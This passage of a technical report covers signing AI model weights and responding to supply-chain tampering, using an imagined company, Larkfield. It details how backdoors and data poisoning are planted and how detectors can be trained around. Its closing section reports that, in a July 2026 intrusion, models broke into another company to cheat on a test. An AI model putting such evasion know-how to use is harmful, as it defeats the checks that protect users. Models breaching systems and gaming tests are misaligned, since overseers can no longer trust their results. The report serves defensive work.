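Signing earlier can narrow this gap. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends one signed statement when training ends and another at publication. If the pipeline signs the weights at 06:00 and an engineer publishes them at 09:00, different digests in the two statements would show that somebody changed the file in those three hours. The coalition also describes provenance claims, which are signed statements of the process and inputs that produced a model. These could show that a run used an unfamiliar dataset, unless the intruder had also altered the system that writes them. If someone corrupted the training data, all the digests would still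 match, and Larkfield would have to test how the model behaves.

### Converted copies

Many people don't run the files that the model's owner signed. They download a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the owner often makes the copy. Its digests differ from the original's, so the owner's signature can't be used to verify it. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that shows only who published it, not whether they converted the original faithfully.

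A customer could check the copy by repeating the conversion and comparing digests. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that use GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None of the 198 that contained suitable files recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion, such as the compiler and its settings. One reason is that GGUF has no field for the build environment.

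Some of these copies can be reproduced with more information. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the 4-bit files of the most common type. After they supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact number of bits used for each part of the model, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five on another.

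The compiler setting affects rounding. A processor can multiply two numbers, round the result, add a third and round again, or it can do both operations together and round once. The answers sometimes differ slightly, which can change the stored weights and therefore the digest. So a mismatch is poor evidence of tampering unless the customer used the same settings. Liu and Tsai found one setting that gave identical files on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality, but that setting is not the default in the usual conversion software.

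Larkfield can avoid the problem for its own customers by making the 4-bit copy itself and listing it in the signed manifest. GGUF keeps the tokenizer in the same file as the weights, so a digest of the whole file covers both.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest among large publishers. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's security documentation, however, says only that it has "started signing" models and eventually aims to cover the whole catalogue. The documentation may be older, or it may also count models from other publishers. Customers can check whether a particular model is signed by looking for a "Signed" badge.

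NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so its signatures can't reveal tampering before that point. *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums, but customers have to verify the signature separately by hand. They have to find the exact version, download the model, signature and certificate, and then run the check. Customers who do this for every update will probably want to automate it.

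IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore. IBM's *Signature verification* still describes this feature as experimental and warns that it may change. In April, PyPI (2026) listed Red Hat's version of the OpenSSF software as a technology preview.

Google helped develop the standard, and HiddenLayer reports that Google's model site, Kaggle, is adopting it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* names Kaggle and Hugging Face as sites that could build the software into their upload process. They could then reject a model whose signature doesn't match, or sign unsigned models as they arrive. A signature added by the platform would make later changes detectable, but it would not show whether the owner or a thief with the owner's token uploaded the model.

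Owners can use the OpenSSF format whether or not Hugging Face supports it, because they can upload the signature file like any other file. But many customers won't look for a signature that neither the website nor their download software checks.

No one seems to have published a count of how many models on a large hub are signed, or how many customers verify the signatures. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes signing of whole releases as rare on open hubs but gives no figure. According to Kliukovkin, publishers are adopting signing, but verification is still manual when a model is downloaded and run. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduced a tool that automatically checks models before they run on a cluster, though the project called that version an early proof of concept.

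### The cost of hashing a large model

Computing digests takes longer than the other steps, because the software has to read every byte of the model. Kliukovkin measured how long this takes on one cloud machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, using files the size of models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights.

| Size | Download without hashing | Hash during download | Hash after download |
|---|---|---|---|
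| 14 GB | 190.3 seconds | 190.4 seconds | 203.6 seconds |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

Hashing during the download added almost no time, since the processor could compute the digest faster than the data arrived. Hashing afterwards added 7% for the smaller model and 53%, or almost 20 minutes, for the larger one. The machine could keep the smaller model in memory, but it had to read the larger one from disk a second time. These figures don't include the time needed to check the signature itself, which does not depend on the model's size.

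Hashing during the download is therefore the obvious choice, but it can't detect changes that another program on the same machine might later make to the stored model. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying again immediately before loading the model into memory. On Kliukovkin's machine, that would add about 20 minutes to every start of a 140-gigabyte model. A customer could limit the second check to machines where other programs can write to the model's folder, and make the folder read-only on the others.

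The OpenSSF software can also split large files into one-gigabyte pieces and hash several at once. The manifest then contains about 140 digests for the larger model instead of one per file. Parallel hashing should help when the processor is the bottleneck, but not much when the disk is already reading at full speed.

### When a thief has the signing identity

Suppose Larkfield's pipeline trains a new model every Sunday and an engineer signs it through Sigstore on Monday. On Tuesday, 22 September 2026, Larkfield discovers that the engineer's laptop has had malware on it since 10 September. The thief could have used the engineer's account at any time since then.

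Larkfield first locks the account and ends its open sessions. This has to happen at the identity provider, because Sigstore does not handle stolen accounts itself. Larkfield then searches the public log for every signature made with the account and compares the digests with those that its build server recorded on Sundays. The thief had no access to the build server.

| Log entry | Build server's record | What Larkfield can conclude |
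|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 September, 09:10 | Digests match | The engineer signed this version before the theft |
| Monday 14 September, 09:05 | Digests match | The files are good, but only the build record shows it |
| Thursday 17 September, 02:15 | No such build | The thief signed an altered model |
| Monday 21 September, 09:20 | Digests differ | Somebody changed the files before the engineer signed them |

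A monitor would probably have flagged the entry at 02:15 on Thursday. The entry on 21 September is harder to notice because the engineer did sign that morning, but after the malicious software had replaced the weights on the laptop. Reviewing the log for unusual times would miss the replacement, which Larkfield can find only by comparing digests.

The 7 September version is the last one that customers can verify from the signature alone. Larkfield can restore the 14 September version because it has a trusted copy of the digests in the build server's record. If the thief might also have reached the build server, Larkfield should restore the 7 September version instead, or an earlier one if the server was compromised before then.

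Customers' software will still accept the thief's model because it has a valid signature from the right identity. Larkfield could ask customers to reject signatures logged on or after 10 September. The verification examples in Sigstore's documentation specify an identity and a provider but no cut-off date, so customers might have to add that check themselves.

Changing the identity is simpler for Larkfield. It checks the good files against the build server's digests, signs them again with a new account on a clean machine, and tells customers to trust only that account. It also publishes the digests of the two bad versions so customers can search for copies they already downloaded. Customers who need an older version can ask Larkfield to check and sign that too.

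Changing the identity is disruptive if customers have built the old one into many systems. According to a session at KubeCon (2025), a conference for cloud developers, most people would rather recover an identity than abandon it, but nobody can remove false entries from Sigstore's log. If Larkfield keeps the old account, it has to maintain a permanent list of the signatures that customers should reject.

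Recovery is harder if Larkfield signed with a long-lived key and kept no public record of its signatures. The thief can put any date on a forged signature, so one made in September could be dated March and would still verify against the public key. Larkfield then has to stop trusting the key for every version, including the genuine ones, and re-sign only the files whose digests it recorded somewhere the thief could not reach. It has to examine all other files directly.

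## Checking weights and datasets when no trusted copy exists

Digests and signed manifests reveal a change only if somebody recorded the good version before the intruder arrived. Without that record, responders have to check the files themselves for tampering, which an ordinary test of a model's quality may miss, as a 2023 experiment showed.

### One false fact

*PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model from EleutherAI. They worked for Mithril Security, which was building a tool to prove where models come from. They used a published editing method called ROME to change one fact in the weights, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Hugging Face disabled the repository after they announced what they had done.

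The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a standard benchmark about toxic language, so a platform that set a pass mark on this test would have accepted both models or neither.

ToxiGen doesn't cover the moon landing, so the small difference is unsurprising. An average score can't reveal a change to one answer unless someone already suspects that answer. Even a 1,000-question history test with one question about the moon landing would hardly have done better, because the edited model's score would have dropped by only a tenth of a percentage point.

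Huynh later called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact", in a press report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. An investigator could easily have found the change by comparing the model with EleutherAI's original, which was still available. ROME changes a single matrix of weights, so only that matrix would have differed between the two files.

In a harder case, suppose a thief had Larkfield's write token from February to October 2026, and Larkfield published a second model in May, larkfield/replies, which drafts answers to emails. Larkfield made it by fine-tuning a public base model (training it further) on its own examples, and kept no build records. Every version of larkfield/replies dates from the period when the thief had access, so Larkfield has no trusted copy.

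### What Larkfield can examine

The available checks depend on the investigator's access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) distinguish three levels in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. An investigator with the weights, training data and pipeline can compare weights and trace behaviour back to training examples. One with only the deployment's logs and prompts can reconstruct what happened around the model. One who sees only inputs and outputs has to infer the cause from behaviour, with less confidence. Larkfield has the first level of access, while a customer who downloads larkfield/replies has the weights but not the training data.

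| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scan files for code | The files | Any change to the weights that adds no code |
| Compare with an outside copy | A copy with a known download date | Tampering before that date |
| Compare with a related model | The base model and some clean relatives | Backdoors built to resemble ordinary training |
| Test behaviour | A safe machine to run the model on | Triggers that nobody tries |
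| Search for a trigger | The weights and computing time | Triggers or harms of an unexpected kind |

Scanning for malicious code takes the least effort and should come first, because loading a malicious pickle file could compromise the machine that Larkfield uses for the other tests. But a scan would have missed the edited GPT-J. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor in the weights is learned behaviour, with no malicious code for a scanner to find.

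The hidden instruction may also be outside the model file. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists stored memories, startup prompts, retrieved documents and plugins as places where an attacker can hide one. If larkfield/replies looks up old replies as examples before it writes a new one, a thief could plant a false bank account number in those replies. Larkfield would then find nothing wrong with the weights, and replacing them would not help.

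### Outside copies and related models

Customers, mirror sites and research archives may have copies that Larkfield lacks. Larkfield can ask them for the file's digest and the date they downloaded it. If two customers downloaded the model on 20 May and both have the digest that the repository shows for that week, nobody has replaced the file since. The thief could still have altered it before 20 May, so the match doesn't make it a trusted copy. If Larkfield published the model before the theft, a download from before the theft could supply the trusted copy. A mirror that updates automatically is less useful because it may have copied the thief's version.

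Larkfield can also get the base model from its original publisher and subtract those weights from its own. The difference contains everything fine-tuning changed and anything the thief added. Its size is a poor clue to tampering. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that clean fine-tuning altered the weights by only about a tenth of a percent, and that an attacker could pad untouched layers to match that size without weakening the backdoor.

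Khilar therefore looked for changes that act unusually strongly on one particular token, a word or piece of a word. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract the weights of a trusted reference model from the suspect's weights.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on it.
3. Make the same measurement on several clean models fine-tuned from the same base.
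4. Rank the tokens by how far the suspect's value exceeds the normal range for that token.

The third step is essential because two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.78. Both had inherited the pattern from their base model. In one test, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

In tests on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted. A related test, which checks whether a model has any backdoor, at first flagged two of six clean models because they had learned at a different speed from the reference models. After Khilar adjusted for this, the test flagged none of the six and still flagged every backdoored model in that run.

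This approach would suit Larkfield, which can train the clean models itself on public data, and those models don't have to perform the same task as larkfield/replies. However, Khilar tested only models with up to 0.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and many models that people download are far larger. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated clean from backdoored models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 (guessing scores 0.5) at 7 billion. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), an account of a US intelligence research programme, likewise reports that weight analysis became much less effective on large, complex models.

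An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty for leaving the telltale pattern. The method then identified neither of the two triggers, whatever the strength of the penalty, and the backdoors still worked every time. A thief who only wanted to alter Larkfield's replies might not train the model to evade detection, but a negative result can't rule that out.

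### Comparing activity inside the models

If Larkfield couldn't get the exact base model, it could compare the numbers that two models compute internally while they process the same text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a public model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly did not include the trigger, so the imitation learned the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then gave both models new prompts and looked for the ones on which the models differed most.

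One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this differed from ordinary ones by about 200 standard deviations, while related prompts that didn't trigger it differed by about four. An investigator who didn't know the trigger could therefore start with prompts about the books and work towards it.

The researchers tested the method on backdoors, deliberate underperformance, reward hacking and political censorship, in models from several families. They mainly measured how high the relevant prompts ranked in a list, so their results don't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Somebody still has to read the list and decide whether the model is suspicious. They also made sure that the 518 groups of test prompts included some topics close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain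 such topics, which is plausible when the trigger is Harry Potter but less so when it is a random string of letters.

### Testing how the model behaves

Larkfield can also test the model on an isolated machine, for example by feeding in 10,000 old emails and searching the drafts for unfamiliar links or account numbers. This is worth an afternoon's work because it could expose a crude change that affects every reply. A change with a secret trigger is much harder to find by guessing. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, and trying them all at 100 a second would take over nine months.

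*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) measures how often two prompting methods expose a backdoor trigger without access to the weights. One feeds the model's output back to it as the next input, and the other repeats the same prompt. Across six backdoored models, feeding the output back found a trigger in 2.16% of attempts, and repeating the prompt found one in 0.83%. On clean models, the false-alarm rates were 0.17% and zero, respectively.

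The results behind these averages varied widely between models. With feedback, 10 of 142 attempts revealed a trigger in Qwen-3, but only one of 190 did in the backdoored Llama-3.2. The clean version of Llama-3.2 gave two false alarms in 193 attempts. An alarm was therefore no evidence of a backdoor in that model, although the numbers are too small to estimate how often true and false alarms would occur in a longer test.

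Odd behaviour doesn't prove tampering either. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" Trojans, which are harmful shortcuts a model learns from honest training data, such as always associating cows with grass. If larkfield/replies promises a refund whenever an email mentions a lawyer, a thief may have trained it to do this, or it may have learned from Larkfield's staff giving refunds to everyone who mentioned one. Larkfield should withdraw the model in either case, but would need to look for an intruder only in the first.

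### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft researchers built a scanner that narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger by extracting training data from the model. They found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). If the scanner gives such a model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, the model often outputs one of those examples, including the trigger.

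The scanner does this with 510 settings for how the model selects words, then looks for recurring strings and tests them for three signs of a trigger: the trigger has little effect on how the model processes the rest of the prompt, the model's output becomes more predictable, and its response changes sharply. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any changes the output enough to count as a backdoor. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of one often activates the backdoor.

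The researchers tested 41 models that produced a fixed sentence when they saw the trigger, and the scanner caught 36 of them (88%). It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The backdoored models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers had trained all but two of them, and they also tested two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on models with the fixed sentence:

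| Model family | New scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT and ICLScan did worse here than their developers had reported, even though ICLScan was given the harmful behaviour in advance. A scanner's published detection rate may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works on other people's models.

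Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 13. This matters little to Larkfield, which can investigate one alarm by hand. For a platform with two million models, even a 1% rate would mean about 20,000 false alarms.

The new scanner also depends on the model having memorised its training data. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of this in a backdoored model they had trained themselves. The final step also requires the user to have some idea of the harm to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for backdoors that produce a fixed sentence and another for those that produce insecure code. Both scores might miss a backdoor that changes an account number in an otherwise normal reply.

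A trigger can also be a meaning rather than a specific phrase, such as any indication that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers when they already knew the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

Unreliable backdoors may also be harder to find. In one TrojAI competition, four detectors perfectly separated clean models from models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When Reese and colleagues tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell roughly to guessing. The drop was small, however, in an earlier competition with a different kind of language model. A thief might accept an unreliable trigger, since one that works half the time could be enough in a model that answers thousands of emails.

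### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better scanners will not remove all doubt about whether a model contains a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to every weight. Distinguishing the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing would take an infeasible amount of computation.

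As Khilar summarises it, this part of the proof covers two kinds of small two-layer network. In both, training normally starts by drawing random numbers for the first layer. The attacker instead draws numbers that contain a secret pattern and look random to everyone else. Someone who knows the pattern can use it to control the model's output.

The proof relies on the difficulty of finding such patterns. For one kind of network, a test that exposed the backdoor would also solve a version of "learning with errors", a problem about recovering hidden structure from noisy data that cryptographers also use to build encryption. For the other, it would solve the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. Researchers believe that both problems are infeasible to solve at the required sizes, but nobody has proved it.

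Later work has extended the result. Khilar reports that other researchers have constructed computationally undetectable backdoors in pretrained image models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers a large class of deeper networks. Versions of these networks with and without the backdoor are so statistically similar that even unlimited computing power would not reliably tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs to which the model gives unusually similar outputs. This differs from making a language model obey a secret phrase.

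These results show that no test can certify every possible model as clean, but a particular thief's backdoor may still be detectable, and the scanners above found many real backdoors. The proofs also assume that the observer has no original to compare with. If Larkfield had recorded the digest of its original model, it would notice the replacement however well the thief had hidden the backdoor.

In these constructions, the attacker chooses weights or random numbers directly. Many backdoors instead come from poisoning, in which the attacker adds harmful examples to the training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that an attacker can't use the labels of poisoned examples to install a trigger rule that others can't learn.

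Suppose a thief labels 1,000 emails according to a secret rule, and ordinary training on them produces a model that follows the rule. A defender who has 1,000 examples with the same kind of labels can run the same training and get a model that recognises the thief's triggers. If the defender's model can't learn the rule, the thief's model couldn't have learned it either.

Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule depended on a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when it depended on a much harder mathematical secret.

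Kaneko's result is of limited help to Larkfield because it assumes that the defender already has enough labelled examples of the trigger to reconstruct the rule. Larkfield may not have even one, though examples could turn up in the thief's own files or in customers' complaints. The theorem also doesn't cover a thief who edits the weights directly.

### Comparing rows, labels and sources

The training data may be easier to check than the weights, because people can read it and other systems may have records of it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend hashing and signing datasets to preserve them as evidence. A digest for each row shows which rows changed, whereas a single digest for the whole dataset shows only whether something did. Each row also needs a permanent identifier, so that sorting the file doesn't make every row look new.

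Suppose Larkfield has no old copy of the 40,000 emails it uses to train larkfield/triage. It does have its mail server and the log of the tool in which employees mark each email as urgent or routine, and the thief had no access to either. It can make three comparisons:

| What Larkfield compares | With what | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | Mail server | 180 emails that the server never received |
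| Labels | Labelling tool's log | 70 emails marked urgent by an employee but routine in the dataset |
| Sources | Earlier months | A new sender with 250 emails, all labelled routine |

The 180 invented emails and the 70 with altered labels all came from the new sender. The thief seems to have wanted the model to treat that sender's emails as routine, whatever they contained. Larkfield would have missed the 70 altered labels if it had checked only the text of the emails, and the invented emails if it had checked only the labelling log and ignored rows with no log entry.

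Poisoned records are harder to detect if they arrive through Larkfield's normal pipeline. An attacker could email Larkfield from 250 different addresses, use the same unusual phrase in every email, and mark them all as routine with the customer feedback button. The mail server would have received these emails, and their labels would match the log. Even a trusted copy of the dataset would contain the poisoned rows, because the attacker didn't need to break in to add them.

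Larkfield then has to look for patterns within the data, such as a phrase that almost always comes with one label. Many of these patterns will be innocent. For example, "unsubscribe" probably appears mostly in routine emails. Larkfield can test a suspicious phrase by training the model twice, with and without the rows that contain it, and comparing how the two versions rate new emails that contain the phrase. This is practical for a small model that trains in a few hours. It won't find a trigger that Larkfield hasn't thought to look for, such as a writing style or sentence structure.

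### Two hundred and fifty documents

An attacker may need only a small number of poisoned records to install a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes training 72 language models from scratch with poisoned documents scattered through the data. It reports that 250 of these documents were enough to install a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not.

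Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The trained models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The largest model had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

Random inspection is almost useless at that scale. If the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be 260 million documents. A team that read 10,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of 250 poisoned ones. With 250 poisoned emails among 40,000, Larkfield would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one by reading 500 at random, but the reader might mistake it for an ordinary labelling error.

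The number 250 isn't a general threshold, because gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and a more useful backdoor may need more examples. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger, they again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Responders should therefore not dismiss a few hundred suspicious records because the rest of the dataset is large.

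### When to restore or retrain

Training a suspect model on more clean data often leaves a backdoor in place. Khilar gave 17 backdoored models one more pass through clean data, and their triggers still worked 99% of the time. Souly and colleagues found that much longer clean training slowly weakened a different backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it. According to Reese and colleagues, nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean.

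Testing may also fail to show whether the thief tampered with anything. A scanner might find 88% of the backdoors it was designed for but miss all other kinds. If the thief was equally likely to use either, the scanner would have only a 44% chance of finding a backdoor, and a clean result would lower a 10% risk of tampering only to about 6%.

If Larkfield has any version from before the theft, it should restore that version and accept that the model will be a few months out of date. For larkfield/replies, which has no such version, it should retrain:

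1. Get the base model and its tokenizer from the original publisher, and check their digests or signature.
2. Check the training data, and leave out doubtful rows.
3. Train on a clean machine with reviewed code.
4. Test the new model before publishing it, and record its digests somewhere separate.

The second step has to come before the third because retraining on poisoned data could recreate the backdoor. Larkfield can discard all 250 suspicious emails, even if most of them turn out to be harmless, because they make up less than 1% of its 40,000-email dataset.

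Retraining also makes the old model easier to investigate. Larkfield now has a clean model trained for the same task, so it can give both models the same emails and study those on which they disagree. It could then tell customers whether the replies they sent over the summer probably contained false account numbers, which restoring or retraining alone would not show. Larkfield should therefore keep the suspect model on an isolated machine.

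Starting again may be impractical for a developer whose model took months and millions of dollars to train. Large training runs usually save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate stages. If the developer knows when the poisoned records entered the run, it can go back to the last checkpoint before then and repeat only the later part with clean data. If it doesn't know, more testing is worth the expense, particularly to find the source and date of the records.

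Customers may need protection while this work goes on. If Larkfield has identified the trigger, it can delete the trigger from incoming emails before they reach the model. In Khilar's tests on six backdoors, deleting just the recovered token cut the attacker's average success rate from 100% to 5%. If Larkfield doesn't know the trigger and can't take the model offline, it can remove the model's access to the internet, customer records and the send button. As Matsuoka points out, a model cut off from the network cannot send data out by itself. An employee would still have to check every draft for altered links and account numbers.

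## Guidance and reporting laws compared with the incidents

A company whose publishing token has just been stolen has to act within hours and will probably look for written instructions. NIST's SP 800-61 gives general instructions. Three other documents deal specifically with AI, and all date from 2025, before the Trivy, LiteLLM and July 2026 intrusions.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which also recommended signing all of a model's files together, published the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). One line in the framework gives its approval date as 27 October 2026, but this must be a misprint for 2025, because OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced the framework in November 2025. CoSAI's list of publications (2026) still has the October 2025 edition.

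OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* is at version 1.0, dated 28 July 2025. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, wrote it for security staff who may know little about AI.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. It covers what companies can voluntarily tell the agency about an incident and what the agency does with that information, so it is little help to someone who needs to revoke a token or check a model. Companies that share information this way rely on protections in a 2015 law. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* reported in March 2026 that Congress had let the law lapse twice in five months and extended it only briefly each time. A company should check that the protections are in force before relying on them.

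### Advice on altered files and stolen secrets

OWASP gives the more specific instructions on altered files. It tells responders to recompute the checksums of weights, tokenizers and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model), verify signatures, and replace the files from a trusted source. It also tells them to remove altered files from shared storage, registries and build caches. The Ultralytics and OpenAI cases support checking the caches.

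OWASP recommends comparing the current files with signed records of the good files, if the company has them. Otherwise it recommends reviewing all dependencies and settings, along with datasets, shared libraries and processing code. It also suggests restoring a known-good version, but it doesn't explain in its recovery steps how to identify one when the thief could write to the repository.

Some of the advice is risky if responders take it literally. OWASP tells them to rotate secrets "used during the exposure window", which could leave out secrets that the thief has copied but nobody has used yet. OWASP also recommends regenerating the model's bill of materials, a list of its components, after an incident. If Larkfield generates this list from altered files, the list won't show that they were altered, so Larkfield also needs the list from before the theft for comparison.

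The two guides differ on when to preserve evidence. CoSAI's guide calls for forensic copies, including copies of the weights, before containment. OWASP's chapter on supply-chain attacks starts with removing the container and disconnecting the server, and says to preserve model files and logs only after recovery. CoSAI's order is safer when handling compromised machines, but Larkfield shouldn't wait for copies before it revokes a stolen write token.

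CoSAI also warns that attackers can target the AI tools that investigators use. Hugging Face gave logs written by other AI agents to its language model, and such logs could contain instructions meant to mislead the model. CoSAI suggests running investigators' AI tools in an isolated environment.

### A sample playbook applied to July 2026

CoSAI's framework includes a sample playbook for an attack in which an intruder tricks a server into requesting temporary cloud credentials from an internal address. A thief used this method in 2019 to copy data on over 106 million people from the bank Capital One. Hugging Face's workers could reach an address of this kind too. Once responders suspect such an attack, the playbook has six steps:

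1. Isolate the machine and revoke its credentials.
2. Alert the cloud security team.
3. Remove excessive permissions.
4. Search the storage logs for what the intruder copied or did.
5. Notify regulators and affected customers.
6. Record the cause and the lessons.

In July, about 15 hours passed between the worker disclosing its secrets and the agents gaining full control of a server. Taking the first step that morning, by isolating the worker, might have stopped them.

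After those 15 hours, the playbook would have been much less useful. It covers one machine's cloud credentials and has no steps for listing the other secrets the machine could read, blocking the internal address before issuing replacements, replacing a signing key, or checking stored files. The log search might show that somebody overwrote a model, but only if the owner had been logging writes.

The playbook also puts notification after the log search, which can take days. CoSAI wrote it in CACAO, a format that lets software carry out steps in parallel, so notification could start earlier. The sample playbook also uses a "decision" step type that is missing from the framework's own list of CACAO step types, so software that follows the list strictly would reject it. Responders should treat the playbook as an illustration and test it before relying on it. CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion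 exercises and hands-on drills.

Neither guide's response steps explain how to replace credentials when one gives access to another, a problem that may have caused Aqua's first rotation to fail. They also don't specify who should replace a key that a customer has stored on a platform. CoSAI divides responsibility for matters such as guardrails, prompts and monitoring between providers and consumers of AI, but that division would not make clear which of them should replace Larkfield's database key.

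### Proposals from 2026

Dehghantanha and Homayoun set out what an investigator at each of their levels of access can do in four phases: collecting, preserving, analysing and reporting evidence. In their invented example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product, and the firm, the model's provider and an outside regulator each investigate with a different level of access.

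Evidence on a model platform is split among several parties. Hugging Face can see which token made a commit but has no record of Larkfield's training runs. Larkfield has that record but can't see the platform's storage logs. A customer may have only the downloaded file. Dehghantanha and Homayoun accept that access is often fragmented like this in practice, and note that no standard procedure exists for getting evidence from a provider. Larkfield and Hugging Face would have to work out how to exchange evidence during the incident, unless they had agreed on this beforehand.

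Dehghantanha and Homayoun also recommend collecting the shortest-lived evidence first. For a language model, this includes the text it is processing and the numbers in the processor's memory. If a thief has altered a Space's code, Larkfield should therefore copy the running program's memory before examining the commit history, which will remain available.

Because a hidden instruction may be outside the model file, Matsuoka recommends tracking the origin of all of an AI agent's stored components. Larkfield could do this by recording digests of its adapters, prompt templates, tools and memory as well as its weights.

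Memory is the hardest part because it changes during normal use. If Larkfield's assistant adds 50 entries a day, a single digest of the whole memory will be out of date by the next morning. Larkfield could instead record a digest for each entry and save a dated list every night where the assistant can't change it. If a theft began eight days ago and the memory held 30,000 entries, Larkfield would need to review only the 400 or so new entries and any older ones whose digests had changed.

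This is a proposal based on a threat analysis. Matsuoka cites experiments and incidents that demonstrate separate parts of the threat, but by 5 August 2026 had found no public case of the complete attack, in which a hidden instruction lies dormant in many agents and later makes them cause damage together.

The experts that Gekker and colleagues consulted considered incident-response playbooks highly cost-effective but did not rank them among the ten most important priorities. They ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second. The July case gives some support to that ranking, since OpenAI and Hugging Face spent several days investigating the same incident separately. The agenda discloses that several of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, but its examples of such recommendations do not include playbooks.

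NIST may produce more specific guidance. At a workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026, *AI Incident Management*) asked whether existing guidance was sufficient. They said NIST planned to update its practices for attacks on AI systems and to write separate recommendations for harm from misuse or malfunction. The July intrusion would fit both categories, because Hugging Face suffered an attack on infrastructure that stores AI models and OpenAI had to deal with models that broke into another company to cheat on a test. Guidance that treats these as separate problems would need to explain how the two companies should work together.

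### Data-breach notices under the GDPR

CoSAI lists several laws that require companies to report incidents, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and advises companies to consult a lawyer, but doesn't give the reporting deadlines.

Article 33 of the GDPR requires a company to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal-data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company generally also has to tell the people affected without undue delay. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only when the risk is high, so companies should check whether these changes have taken effect.

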